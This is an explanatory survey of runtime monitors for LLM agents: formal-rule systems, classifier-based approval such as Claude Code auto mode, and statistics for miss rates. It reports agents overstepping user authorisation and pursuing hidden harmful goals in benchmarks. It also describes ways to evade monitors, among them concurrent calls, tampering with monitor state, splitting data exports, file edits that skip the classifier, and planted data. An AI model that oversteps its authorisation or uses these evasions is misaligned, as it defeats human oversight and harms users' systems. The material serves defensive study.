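Ferrando also proves when blocking does prevent every violation of a safety property. Four conditions are enough:

1. Every effect passes through a point where the monitor can hold it.
2. The system checks and carries out actions one at a time.
3. The monitor rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejection stops the action, and so does a failure of the monitor.

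Each of these is achievable but easy to get wrong. The first requires engineers to find every way of causing an effect. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and that the definition of *send* has to include them all. For a coding agent, these might include a web request, a push to a shared code repository, or a file saved in a folder that another program copies to the cloud.

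The second condition fails if an agent can make several calls at once. For example, it might ask to read the password file and to send a message at the same time. If the monitor checks both calls while the machine is still in the Clean state, it will approve both, and the read may finish before the message goes out.

The agent must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. A coding agent that can write to the file where the monitor stores its state could change Tainted back to Clean. Restarting the monitor has the same effect if it begins each session in the Clean state. An agent with long-term memory can then read a secret on Monday and send it on Tuesday without breaking the rule in either session.

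Choosing which events a monitor ignores can change what its rule allows. Ferrando considers a rule that requires approval within the last six events. If engineers stop sending routine diagnostic events to the monitor to save time, an old approval will appear more recent than it is, and the monitor may accept it.

Harm spread over many small steps is also mainly an engineering problem. Suppose an agent may export at most 100 customer records, but the monitor checks this limit on each call separately. The agent can then take all 4,000 records in 80 calls of 50. A monitor that keeps a running total would block the third call. The limit on the total is an ordinary safety property, and the monitor needs only a counter to enforce it. The earlier example of an agent that exports a table to a folder and then shares the folder is even easier to catch, because the monitor needs to remember only one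 fact about the folder.

Ligatti and colleagues cite a proof by Fong that limiting a monitor's memory limits what it can enforce. Schneider describes a rule about the sum of all past values that needs unbounded storage, but he sees no reason to expect that the rules people want in real systems will need much storage.

Knowing what to count is much harder. The running total catches exports of customer records only because someone expected them. It will miss an agent that sends the same data as screenshots, or that makes hundreds of separately reasonable changes to access rights until anyone in the company can read the payroll. Dantas and colleagues call such harms "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic". To enforce a rule against them, someone has to specify exactly which combinations are harmful, and language models cannot yet reliably turn such requirements into formal ones.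 On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues report, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

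## How well do monitors with formal rules work?

Monitors with formal rules for language-model agents intervene at different points. VeriGuard verifies a rule before the agent starts work. AgentSpec checks each tool call after the model has written it, and Agent-C can check one while the model is still writing it. Tether runs each command in a sandbox and checks its effects. ProbGuard and AgentGuard estimate how likely it is that something will go wrong later in the run.

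### Checking one call at a time

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the agent that removes duplicate customers, the trigger could be a deletion, the condition could be that it affects more than 100 customers, and the response could be to block it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that AgentSpec cannot express rules about the data behind the tools, such as "show an order only to the customer who placed it".

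Kamath and colleagues also ran AgentSpec on simulated customer-service tasks with three open-weight Qwen3 models. The agents followed the company's rules in 82% of tasks with AgentSpec and in 38% with no monitor. But Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves and were comparing AgentSpec with their own system, Agent-C, so the 82% may understate what AgentSpec can do.

A rule is also software, so it may contain bugs. VeriGuard, which Dantas and colleagues class as a theorem-proving method, checks code against a formal contract in advance. A contract for the deletion rule might be "if this function returns *allow*, the command affects at most 100 customers". A proof covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to test, but it doesn't show whether 100 is the right limit.

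### How Agent-C works

In one test task, a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a camera. The shop requires the agent to identify a customer before doing anything else. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges other models' actions, looked up the order and disclosed its details without first identifying her.

In Agent-C, developers write this requirement as a formal rule. In simplified form, for every step t and order o:

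call(t) = get_order(o) → there is a step t′ < t where call(t′) = find_user and output(t′) = owner(o).

Agent-C then handles each tool call as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C checks the type of each argument and looks up any facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates both the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
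4. Z3, a program that decides whether formulas can all be true together, looks for some continuation of the trace that would satisfy the rules.
5. If Z3 finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another. After a fixed number of failures, the model gets an error message to read before its next attempt.

In Sofia Li's case, the agent tries to call get_order first. Because no step comes before it, the call breaks the rule, and nothing the agent does later can fix that. Once the agent has identified her, the same call satisfies the rule if she owns the order.

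With an open-weight model, Agent-C can delete just the faulty part of a call and let the model continue from there. It can't do this with GPT-5 or Claude, because their developers don't reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Instead, Agent-C waits for the complete call and asks the model to try again if the call breaks a rule. GPT-5 can still write a forbidden call, but Agent-C won't run it. Deleting just the faulty part works better than asking again. The smallest Qwen3 model completed 42.1% of ordinary retail tasks with the first method and 36.5% with the second, and it produced 40% fewer tokens with the first.

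Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace obeys the rules before a call that Agent-C allows, it still obeys them afterward. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the data while the agent works. In a real shop, someone else might cancel an order between Agent-C's check and the agent's refund. Rules about what the agent must do later are harder to enforce. If the agent has to close every file it opens, Agent-C can detect at the end of the run that a file is still open, but can't make the model close it. The run then ends in an error state, which the guarantee for complete runs does not cover.

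### What does 100% conformance mean?

The evaluation used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. Kamath and colleagues added 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a refund to a different account. They ran every task three times.

Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The averages hide large differences between the types of task:

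| Agent | Retail | Airline | Adversarial retail | Adversarial airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 70.0% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
| Either model with Agent-C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A score of 100% means the agent obeyed the encoded rules. Since Agent-C blocks any call that breaks them, a lower score would mainly have indicated a bug. Kamath and colleagues also report 0% harm with Agent-C, but they count a run as harmful only if the agent both breaks the rules and achieves the attacker's goal, so the 0% follows from the 100% and isn't separate evidence of safety.

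An agent can satisfy the rules without serving their purpose. For actions that need the customer's consent, the researchers gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, to record that the customer has agreed. The model decides when to call it, so if the model misreads a reply and records consent that the customer never gave, the trace still satisfies the rule. The agent with the duplicate customers could likewise obey every rule about identification and consent and still delete thousands of orders through the cascade.

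The agents also completed more tasks with Agent-C. GPT-5's share of completed tasks rose from 71.0% to 73.6% in retail and from 38.0% to 42.8% on airline tasks. Claude's rose by 3.9 percentage points in retail and 1.5 on airline tasks. With the largest Qwen3 model, the share more than doubled in retail, from 25.5% to 53.3%, though AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on airline tasks. Some of the increase may come from the scoring, which counts a task as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules. An agent that used to finish a task by breaking a rule gains a point if it now finishes without breaking one. With the largest Qwen3 model, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

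### How Tether works

Rules about tool calls are less useful when the tool is a terminal, because a command such as `python clean.py` could do almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies its rules to what a command does. Like Caper, it first runs the command in a disposable sandbox, but it checks the result against fixed rules instead of using a language model.

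In their example, an agent may upload a status report to GitHub but must not send out the company's list of servers. Tether gives every file a label, here Public or Sensitive, and its rule allows uploads of Public files only. The agent runs three commands:

| Command | Report's label before | Report's label after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Public | Allow |
| Copy the server list over the report | Public | Sensitive | Allow |
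| Upload the report | Sensitive | Sensitive | Block |

The first and third commands are identical, and only the label tells them apart. For each command, Tether does the following:

1. It runs the command on a temporary layer above the real files, and a proxy holds every outgoing network request.
2. It records the command's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file.
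3. It translates these into a sequence of abstract actions, of which there are 11 kinds, such as read, copy and upload.
4. It checks each action against the rules and updates the labels.
5. If the rules allow every action, it makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them. It forwards or drops each network request according to the actions seen up to that point.

A copy is labeled at least as sensitive as its source, so the label follows the data through any number of copies. The agent's context has a label too. When the agent reads a sensitive file, its context becomes sensitive, and so does any file it then writes from that context.

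Dogwood, a rule language from Amazon Web Services, works from a log of past events and has no such labels. A precise Dogwood rule needs a separate pattern for each chain of copies. If there are three ways to copy a file, covering chains of up to three copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 patterns, and none of them matches a chain of four. A broader rule could block every upload of a file written after the agent read the server list, but it would also block uploads of harmless files.

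Tether cannot track what a program does with data in its memory. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as if it may contain data from the first. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing a leak. A command can also send a permitted request before it does something forbidden. Tether would then discard the file changes, but the request would already have been sent.

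### What Tether proves

The rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so the monitor runs the same rules that the proofs cover. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24 rules, including that no *Secret* data (a stricter label than Sensitive) ever enters the agent's context.

The argument for that property is by induction. Suppose the context's label is at most Sensitive. Only two kinds of action can raise it, reading a file and receiving data from the network, and the rules forbid both when the source is Secret. So the label is still at most Sensitive after any permitted action. The same reasoning applies to each later action, however long the run is. A language model drafts the proofs, but Lean rejects any draft that contains an error.

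The proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't cover the translation from real commands, and an attacker will look for errors there. To test the translation, Sistla and colleagues ran randomly generated file operations through it and had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, attack the whole system on ten tasks. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version. Among other gaps, that version didn't track hard links, which give one file several names. The success rate had fallen to 0% by the third version.

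### Tether's results

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews each action. They replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent does only ordinary software work, and in others it also pursues a hidden harmful goal.

| Monitor | Attacks stopped, MonitoringBenchHonest | Attacks stopped, LinuxArena | Harmless runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked, LinuxArena |
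|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 145 of 145 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 142 of 145 | 35.3% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 164 of 199 | 143 of 145 | 14.7% | 1.7% |

Tether clearly did better on the first benchmark. On LinuxArena, the language model with Tether's rules missed two attacks but blocked only a third as many harmless runs as Tether did. The model also missed attacks hidden inside scripts, which Tether could catch because it ran the scripts.

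These figures probably overstate how well Tether works. Sistla and colleagues refined its rules on traces from the benchmarks until they stopped blocking too many harmless runs, so the results show how well the rules handle cases like the ones used to refine them. The tests also used recorded runs, so the attackers couldn't adapt to Tether.

The table covers only runs in which Tether can trace and model every action. Of the other runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena depend on what some content means, such as malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases. Tether can recognise these but not follow them in detail, so it can only block them or ask the user. An agent whose job is to clean up a customer database would therefore get little done under the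 current version of Tether.

Tether blocked 74 harmless runs. In 50, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and in seven it had contacted an undeclared website. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 blocks correct. In the other 17, a command such as a search through every file on the computer had incidentally opened secret files. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for every attack it stopped, given its overall false-alarm rate of 4.7%.

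### Estimating the risk ahead

ProbGuard and AgentGuard try to give a warning before the agent proposes a forbidden action. They learn a probabilistic model of the agent's behavior and use it to estimate what may happen next. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, and ProbGuard was the only system among them based on such a model.

To use *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), a developer first defines a set of states, such as "collecting information" and "trying a fix". Each time the agent acts, AgentGuard records the move from one state to the next and updates its estimate of how often that move occurs. A program called Storm then uses the resulting Markov decision process to calculate quantities such as the highest probability of reaching a given state. If a result crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

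Suppose AgentGuard has recorded 100 moves out of the "editing" state. In 95 cases the agent ran its tests, and in five it overwrote the team's shared code without testing. Half of the tests pass, which ends the task, and the other half send the agent back to editing. The risk r that an agent now in the editing state will eventually overwrite the shared code satisfies

r = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × r,

so r is about 9.5%, nearly double the risk at the next step alone.

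With only 100 observations, the estimate is rough. The true chance of overwriting the code at each edit could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, which puts r between about 4% and 20%. Rare disasters are even harder to estimate, because an action the agent has never taken has an observed frequency of zero, and a model built from frequencies alone would predict no risk from it. The developer's list of states also has to include whatever makes the action dangerous. For example, if "editing" covers both a test copy and the live system, the model averages the two.

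Koohestani's demonstration used RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs, and concentrated on predicting success, cost and endless loops. It has no measurements of prevented harm.

### Using several monitors together

None of these methods suits every rule. Ferrando gives the example of an agent that responds to computer failures. The agent needs approval and a recent checkpoint before it attempts a repair. This rule is about the order of events, so it suits temporal logic. When the agent sends a report to an outside company, the monitor has to check the report's destination and content, which is easier to do with an ordinary program.

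Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, gives each monitor only the information it needs and converts the verdicts into a common form, such as permit, reject or inconclusive. A separate component combines them, for example by blocking the action if any monitor rejects it. Developers can replace a monitor without changing the rest of the system. They also have to decide what happens when a monitor doesn't return a verdict in time. Allowing the action keeps the agent working, but it also lets an attacker bypass the monitor by slowing it down.

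In a controlled experiment, Ferrando combined a temporal monitor with a program that checked reports. Removing either left some requirements unenforced, which supports using different methods together. However, the experiment tested whether the parts work together and did not measure how many attacks they stop.

### What recorded runs leave out

Public benchmarks contain thousands of recorded runs that seem ideal for testing rules about a run's history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed such runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that handles data and time limits. The paper's five general rules each require approval before one kind of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

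On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o (70.1%). On STAC, a set of attacks built from steps that look harmless individually, they flagged 347 of 483 (71.8%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%), which is too many for automatic blocking.

Kekatos and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to the recordings. The benchmarks rarely record whether anyone approved an action and never record when it happened. Without recorded approvals, the rule "delete nothing without approval" becomes "delete nothing", and a simple list of forbidden words would give the same results. The effect is greatest in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because the agent's job is to pay people.

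In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, the alarm came at that call, which is early enough to prevent the harm only if the monitor can stop the call before it runs.

Even a correct rule can fail if the software misidentifies events. An early version of the monitor recognised approvals by looking for words such as "ack", short for "acknowledge", so it mistook tools for the messaging service Slack for approvals. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. In one STAC attack, the agent called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` before it deleted something. The monitor counted this call as approval and didn't flag the deletion, although the tool's name doesn't show that a person approved anything.

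Richer records help, but attackers can write to them too. For example, if a rule allows payments only to accounts that have already appeared in the trace, an attacker could plant an account number in an email that the agent reads. Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line defeated a simple check of data sources in 94% to 99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each piece of data to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack without lowering detection or adding false alarms. The researchers propose a standard 12-field format so that future benchmarks record the information needed to check such rules.

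### Where do the rules come from?

Most organisations state their rules in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formulas. Language models produce well-formed formulas much more reliably than correct ones, according to Dantas and colleagues. "After reading a secret file, send nothing" should become G(read → G ¬send). A model might write G(read → X ¬send), which is also well-formed but forbids sending only at the next step. An agent could then read a password, wait one step and send it without the monitor reporting a violation.

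At most about a third of translations were correct on the PDDL benchmark, but it tested older models, so it is a poor guide to current ones. Kamath and colleagues got a better result when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate τ-bench's retail policy into Agent-C's language. The translated rules included some unnecessary checks, but with the smallest Qwen3 model as the agent, they matched the handwritten rules, with 100% conformance and 42.1% of tasks completed. This is encouraging, but it concerns one short policy about a known set of tools, and the test wouldn't reveal a missing rule that none of the tasks needed.

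Sistla and colleagues developed Tether's rules iteratively. In each round, a language model proposed a set of rules, the researchers tested it on benchmark runs, and Lean checked whether the seven properties still held. Reviewing seven short properties is easier than reviewing 24 rules full of exceptions, and a failed proof can expose a loophole in the rules. But people still have to choose the properties, and Lean won't check whether the rules keep paid subscriptions running unless someone includes that as a property.

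Experience with older systems suggests that writing practical rules is slow. According to Sistla and colleagues, the security community took about five years to develop them for SELinux, which controls what programs may do on a Linux computer.

### How strong is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for the field's nine main claims with GRADE, which medical researchers use to judge how far they can trust a finding. Two claims were rated "moderate". The other seven got the lowest rating, "very low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting. In one study of household agents, for instance, runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%, but that is weak evidence of how well it would work for agents that manage databases.

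The reviewers also assessed the 38 studies for risk of bias. Six were at low risk, 14 at moderate risk and 12 at high risk, often because the researchers had tested a system in only one setting or used a language model to grade the results. The other six made no claims that an experiment could test.

One person selected the review's 38 studies. When the team repeated the search in September 2026, it found only 13 of them, plus ten relevant studies that the first search should have caught. Tether and the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues are not among the 38, so the review's ratings don't reflect their results.

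## How reliable are AI classifiers and people as monitors?

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and it deletes an old one. Whether the deletion does harm depends on who owned the branch and what the user meant, and no rule written in advance can settle either question. Products that let agents work on real systems therefore leave such decisions to a person or a second language model.

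The best-documented case is auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code that Tether's developers used for comparison. It replaces the person who approves each command with a *classifier*, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that newer versions start in auto mode on every plan. Much of the evidence for auto mode comes from Anthropic's measurements of its own product.

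### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens to each tool call:

1. Tools that can only read, such as file search, run without a check. So do commands that match a narrow rule set by the user, such as one that allows `npm test`.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because the user can review them later through version control.
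3. Other calls, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags a call, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons in writing and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. If it is running unattended, it ends the run.

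The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the output of tools, which may contain an attacker's text. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier has no evidence of whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up.

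When Anthropic included the missing text, the classifier did worse on a set of harmful actions. It missed the fewest when shown only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. An agent's written reasoning can expose some harmful plans, but it isn't always accurate.

### Anthropic's first measurements

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. One set, the "overeager" actions, consists of real cases in which an agent, while trying to help, went beyond what the user had authorised.

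| Stage | Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 | Invented data leaks missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged. A 17% rate implies nine misses out of 52. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

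In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

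An employee had refused each of the 52 actions, or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier may be more likely to miss those too.

Counting blocks in normal use doesn't fill this gap, because blocks can be false alarms. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

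### Do people catch more?

People who have to approve every command tend to stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, and later reported 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because careful users would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were safe. To measure how many dangerous commands people miss, researchers have to show them some that are known to be dangerous.

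Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
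| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode caught 937 (89%). Together, they would have caught only 943. The testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed and 15% of those it caught, so they tended to miss the same commands as auto mode.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it may be smaller in real work, because the testers were using an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, we can infer little about others from auto mode's 89%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is judging what the user consented to.

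Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who approve quickly also get through more prompts, which could explain part of it. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. The theory of asking for help assumes a mentor who never tires, and these testers fell far short of that.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But some users choose manual approval for their riskiest work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if manual approval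 worked as well as auto mode.

For many users, the alternative to auto mode is no review. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests whose limits are easy to overstep. One request is "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The system also contains jobs for other tickets and someone else's job for the same ticket. Each request has a fixed list of the items the agent may change.

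The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected items outside the request, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81%.

| Actions | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
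| Total | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The file edits became a problem because each test environment kept its list of jobs or stored objects in a file inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the list instead. The classifier would have checked the command, but it never received the edit. On the tasks that involved cleaning up stored files, auto mode missed 78 of 84 unsafe actions, 49 of them edits. Real computing clusters rarely let someone cancel a job by editing a project file, so the benchmark probably exaggerates the risk from such edits. The risk is more realistic for projects that define their servers in files.

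Even without the edits, the classifier missed most unsafe actions. It would have needed the output of an earlier command to know whose job it was, but Anthropic withholds that output from the classifier. Ji and colleagues also found that the classifier missed a larger share of unsafe actions when the request named one target than when it covered many, though the mix of tasks explains part of this difference.

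The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without checks, a difference of about four tasks. Each request ran only once, and a language model judged the actions. Its judgements matched a person's in 44 of 50 sampled cases, and reversing the six labels that differed would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### Why the miss rates differ

Ji and colleagues state that their 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. A miss rate depends on the mix of harmful actions in the test as well as on the monitor. If wₖ is the share of harmful actions that are of kind k, and mₖ is the miss rate for that kind, then

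overall miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … .

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of clear violations and 80% of ambiguous ones. If one harmful action in ten is ambiguous, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%. If all are ambiguous, the same monitor misses 80%. These invented rates show how both results could be correct. To predict how often auto mode will miss harm at a particular company, we would need to know what mix of harmful actions the company's agents attempt.

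### Later tests

Anthropic's August announcement describes changes that give the classifier more information, though it doesn't mention AmPermBench. For example, the classifier is now shown which files have changed before a command that could discard unsaved work. Anthropic made some of these changes after Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and auto mode also improved on the ones Apollo kept secret from Anthropic.

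In October, Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a different agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the SABER tasks with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when an agent ran without approval in a different test setup. When the harm was hidden inside a tool, the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. In one case, the user asked the agent to run `make migrate`, which also dropped three database tables. Auto mode allowed it because the user had requested that exact command.

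Wu and colleagues also found that giving the approving model the full conversation, instead of the command alone, could not replace Caper's sandbox reports. Harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, but the model wrongly blocked 61.8% of harmless commands, up from 52%.

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether auto mode blocks actions that a task doesn't need. They took everyday tasks, such as updating a rent payment, and had the agent propose unnecessary tool calls, such as a transfer to a stranger. They weighted each call from 1, for a harmless read, to 27, for an irreversible action involving money or other people. Auto mode allowed 30% of the unnecessary calls by weight. A rule that allowed every tool the task uses, with any arguments, would have let through 36%.

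Four other systems allowed 8% to 13%, but they refused 5% to 40% of the calls that the task permitted, while auto mode refused at most 2.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because auto mode could judge only the calls that its agent agreed to propose. Sharma and colleagues also found that model-based systems can give different verdicts on the same input.

Clearer instructions can help when the rule itself is unclear. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 23 models on invented tool calls, with and without examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover. Every model caught a larger share of violations with the examples. One model's catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while its false alarm rate fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for a company that sells approval software. Better examples wouldn't have given the classifier in AmPermBench the information it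 lacked about who owned a job.

### What the numbers can prove

Even if Anthropic's 52 actions were a random sample of the harmful actions that agents attempt, nine misses would only place the true miss rate between about 9% and 30%, with 95% confidence. Larger samples narrow this range, but only for the kind of action tested.

When a test finds no misses at all, the calculation is the same as for the database agent's 300 clean runs. After n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate p comes from

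(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 tests with no misses, or about 474,000 with one miss.

The tests must also be independent. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against its models in auto mode. If the attacks were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs, which ran the evaluation, used 72 scenarios and repeated each ten times. If every repeat of a scenario gives the same result, there are only 72 independent tests, and the bound is about 4%. The result is also weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the latest Claude models ran without it.

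A safety target can be easier to test if engineers split it into two parts:

risk per call = chance that the agent attempts harm × chance that the monitor misses it.

If an agent attempts harm on average once in 1,000 calls and the monitor misses 1% of attempts, the chance of harm is 1 in 100,000 per call, or about 1% over 1,000 calls. If the monitor misses 17% of attempts, the chance of harm over 1,000 calls is about 16%, compared with 63% without a monitor.

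Testing the 1% miss rate takes 300 harmful actions instead of 300,000 ordinary calls. But those 300 must resemble what the agent would attempt, and real examples are scarce. Anthropic had collected only 52, so most of the 300 would have to be invented.

### Conformal calibration

Many monitors can give each action a danger score instead of a yes or no. *Conformal calibration* uses known examples to choose the score at which the monitor blocks an action. It works with any score, including one from a learned risk model such as ProbGuard's.

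Suppose engineers have n harmful actions and want to miss at most a share α of future ones. They rank the n scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the score in position

k = α × (n + 1), rounded down.

The monitor blocks every action that scores at least this high. A new harmful action from the same source as the n examples is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if it ranks among the lowest k, so the chance of a miss is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α.

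With 52 harmful examples and a target of 5%, k is 2, so the engineers use the second-lowest score, and the chance of a miss is at most 2/53, or 3.8%. With a target of 1%, k is 0, and the engineers can guarantee the target only by blocking everything. To avoid that, they need at least 99 harmful examples for a 1% target and 99,999 for a target of 1 in 100,000.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the monitor may then block most harmless actions too. Because the guarantee applies only on average, the monitor could still miss every harmful action of one rare kind.

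The argument fails if the new actions don't come from the same source as the examples. A new version of the agent may make different mistakes, and a company may give it a different kind of work. A threshold calibrated on Anthropic's overeager actions would carry no guarantee on AmPermBench. Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. If the agent keeps rewording a refused command until it gets through, its actions are no longer like those in the examples.

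### Sequential tests

A company will want to know if its monitor gets worse after deployment. An ordinary 95% test assumes the company fixes the number of observations in advance. If the company repeats the test after every new result, it will eventually get a false alarm. A *sequential test* lets the company check as often as it likes.

Suppose the company accepts a miss rate of 5% and worries about one of 20%. It regularly audits the agent's work for harmful actions and keeps a running score that starts at 1:

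- When the audit finds a harmful action that the monitor missed, multiply the score by 0.20/0.05 = 4.
- When it finds one that the monitor caught, multiply the score by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.

The company raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the miss rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84, which is about 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. Because the score starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 20 and raises a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however long the test runs. Three misses in a row at the start bring the score to 64 and raise the alarm.

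The test works only if the audit finds the harmful actions that the monitor missed. If auditors find every blocked action but overlook half of the missed ones, the monitor will look better than it is.

A long record of good results also makes the test slow to detect a change. After 50 catches in a row, the score is about 0.0002. If an update then makes the monitor useless, the alarm goes off only after nine misses in a row. The company can avoid this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that three misses in a row always raise the alarm. But then the 5% limit no longer holds, and a monitor that still meets its target will eventually set off a false alarm.

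## What should happen after a monitor blocks an action?

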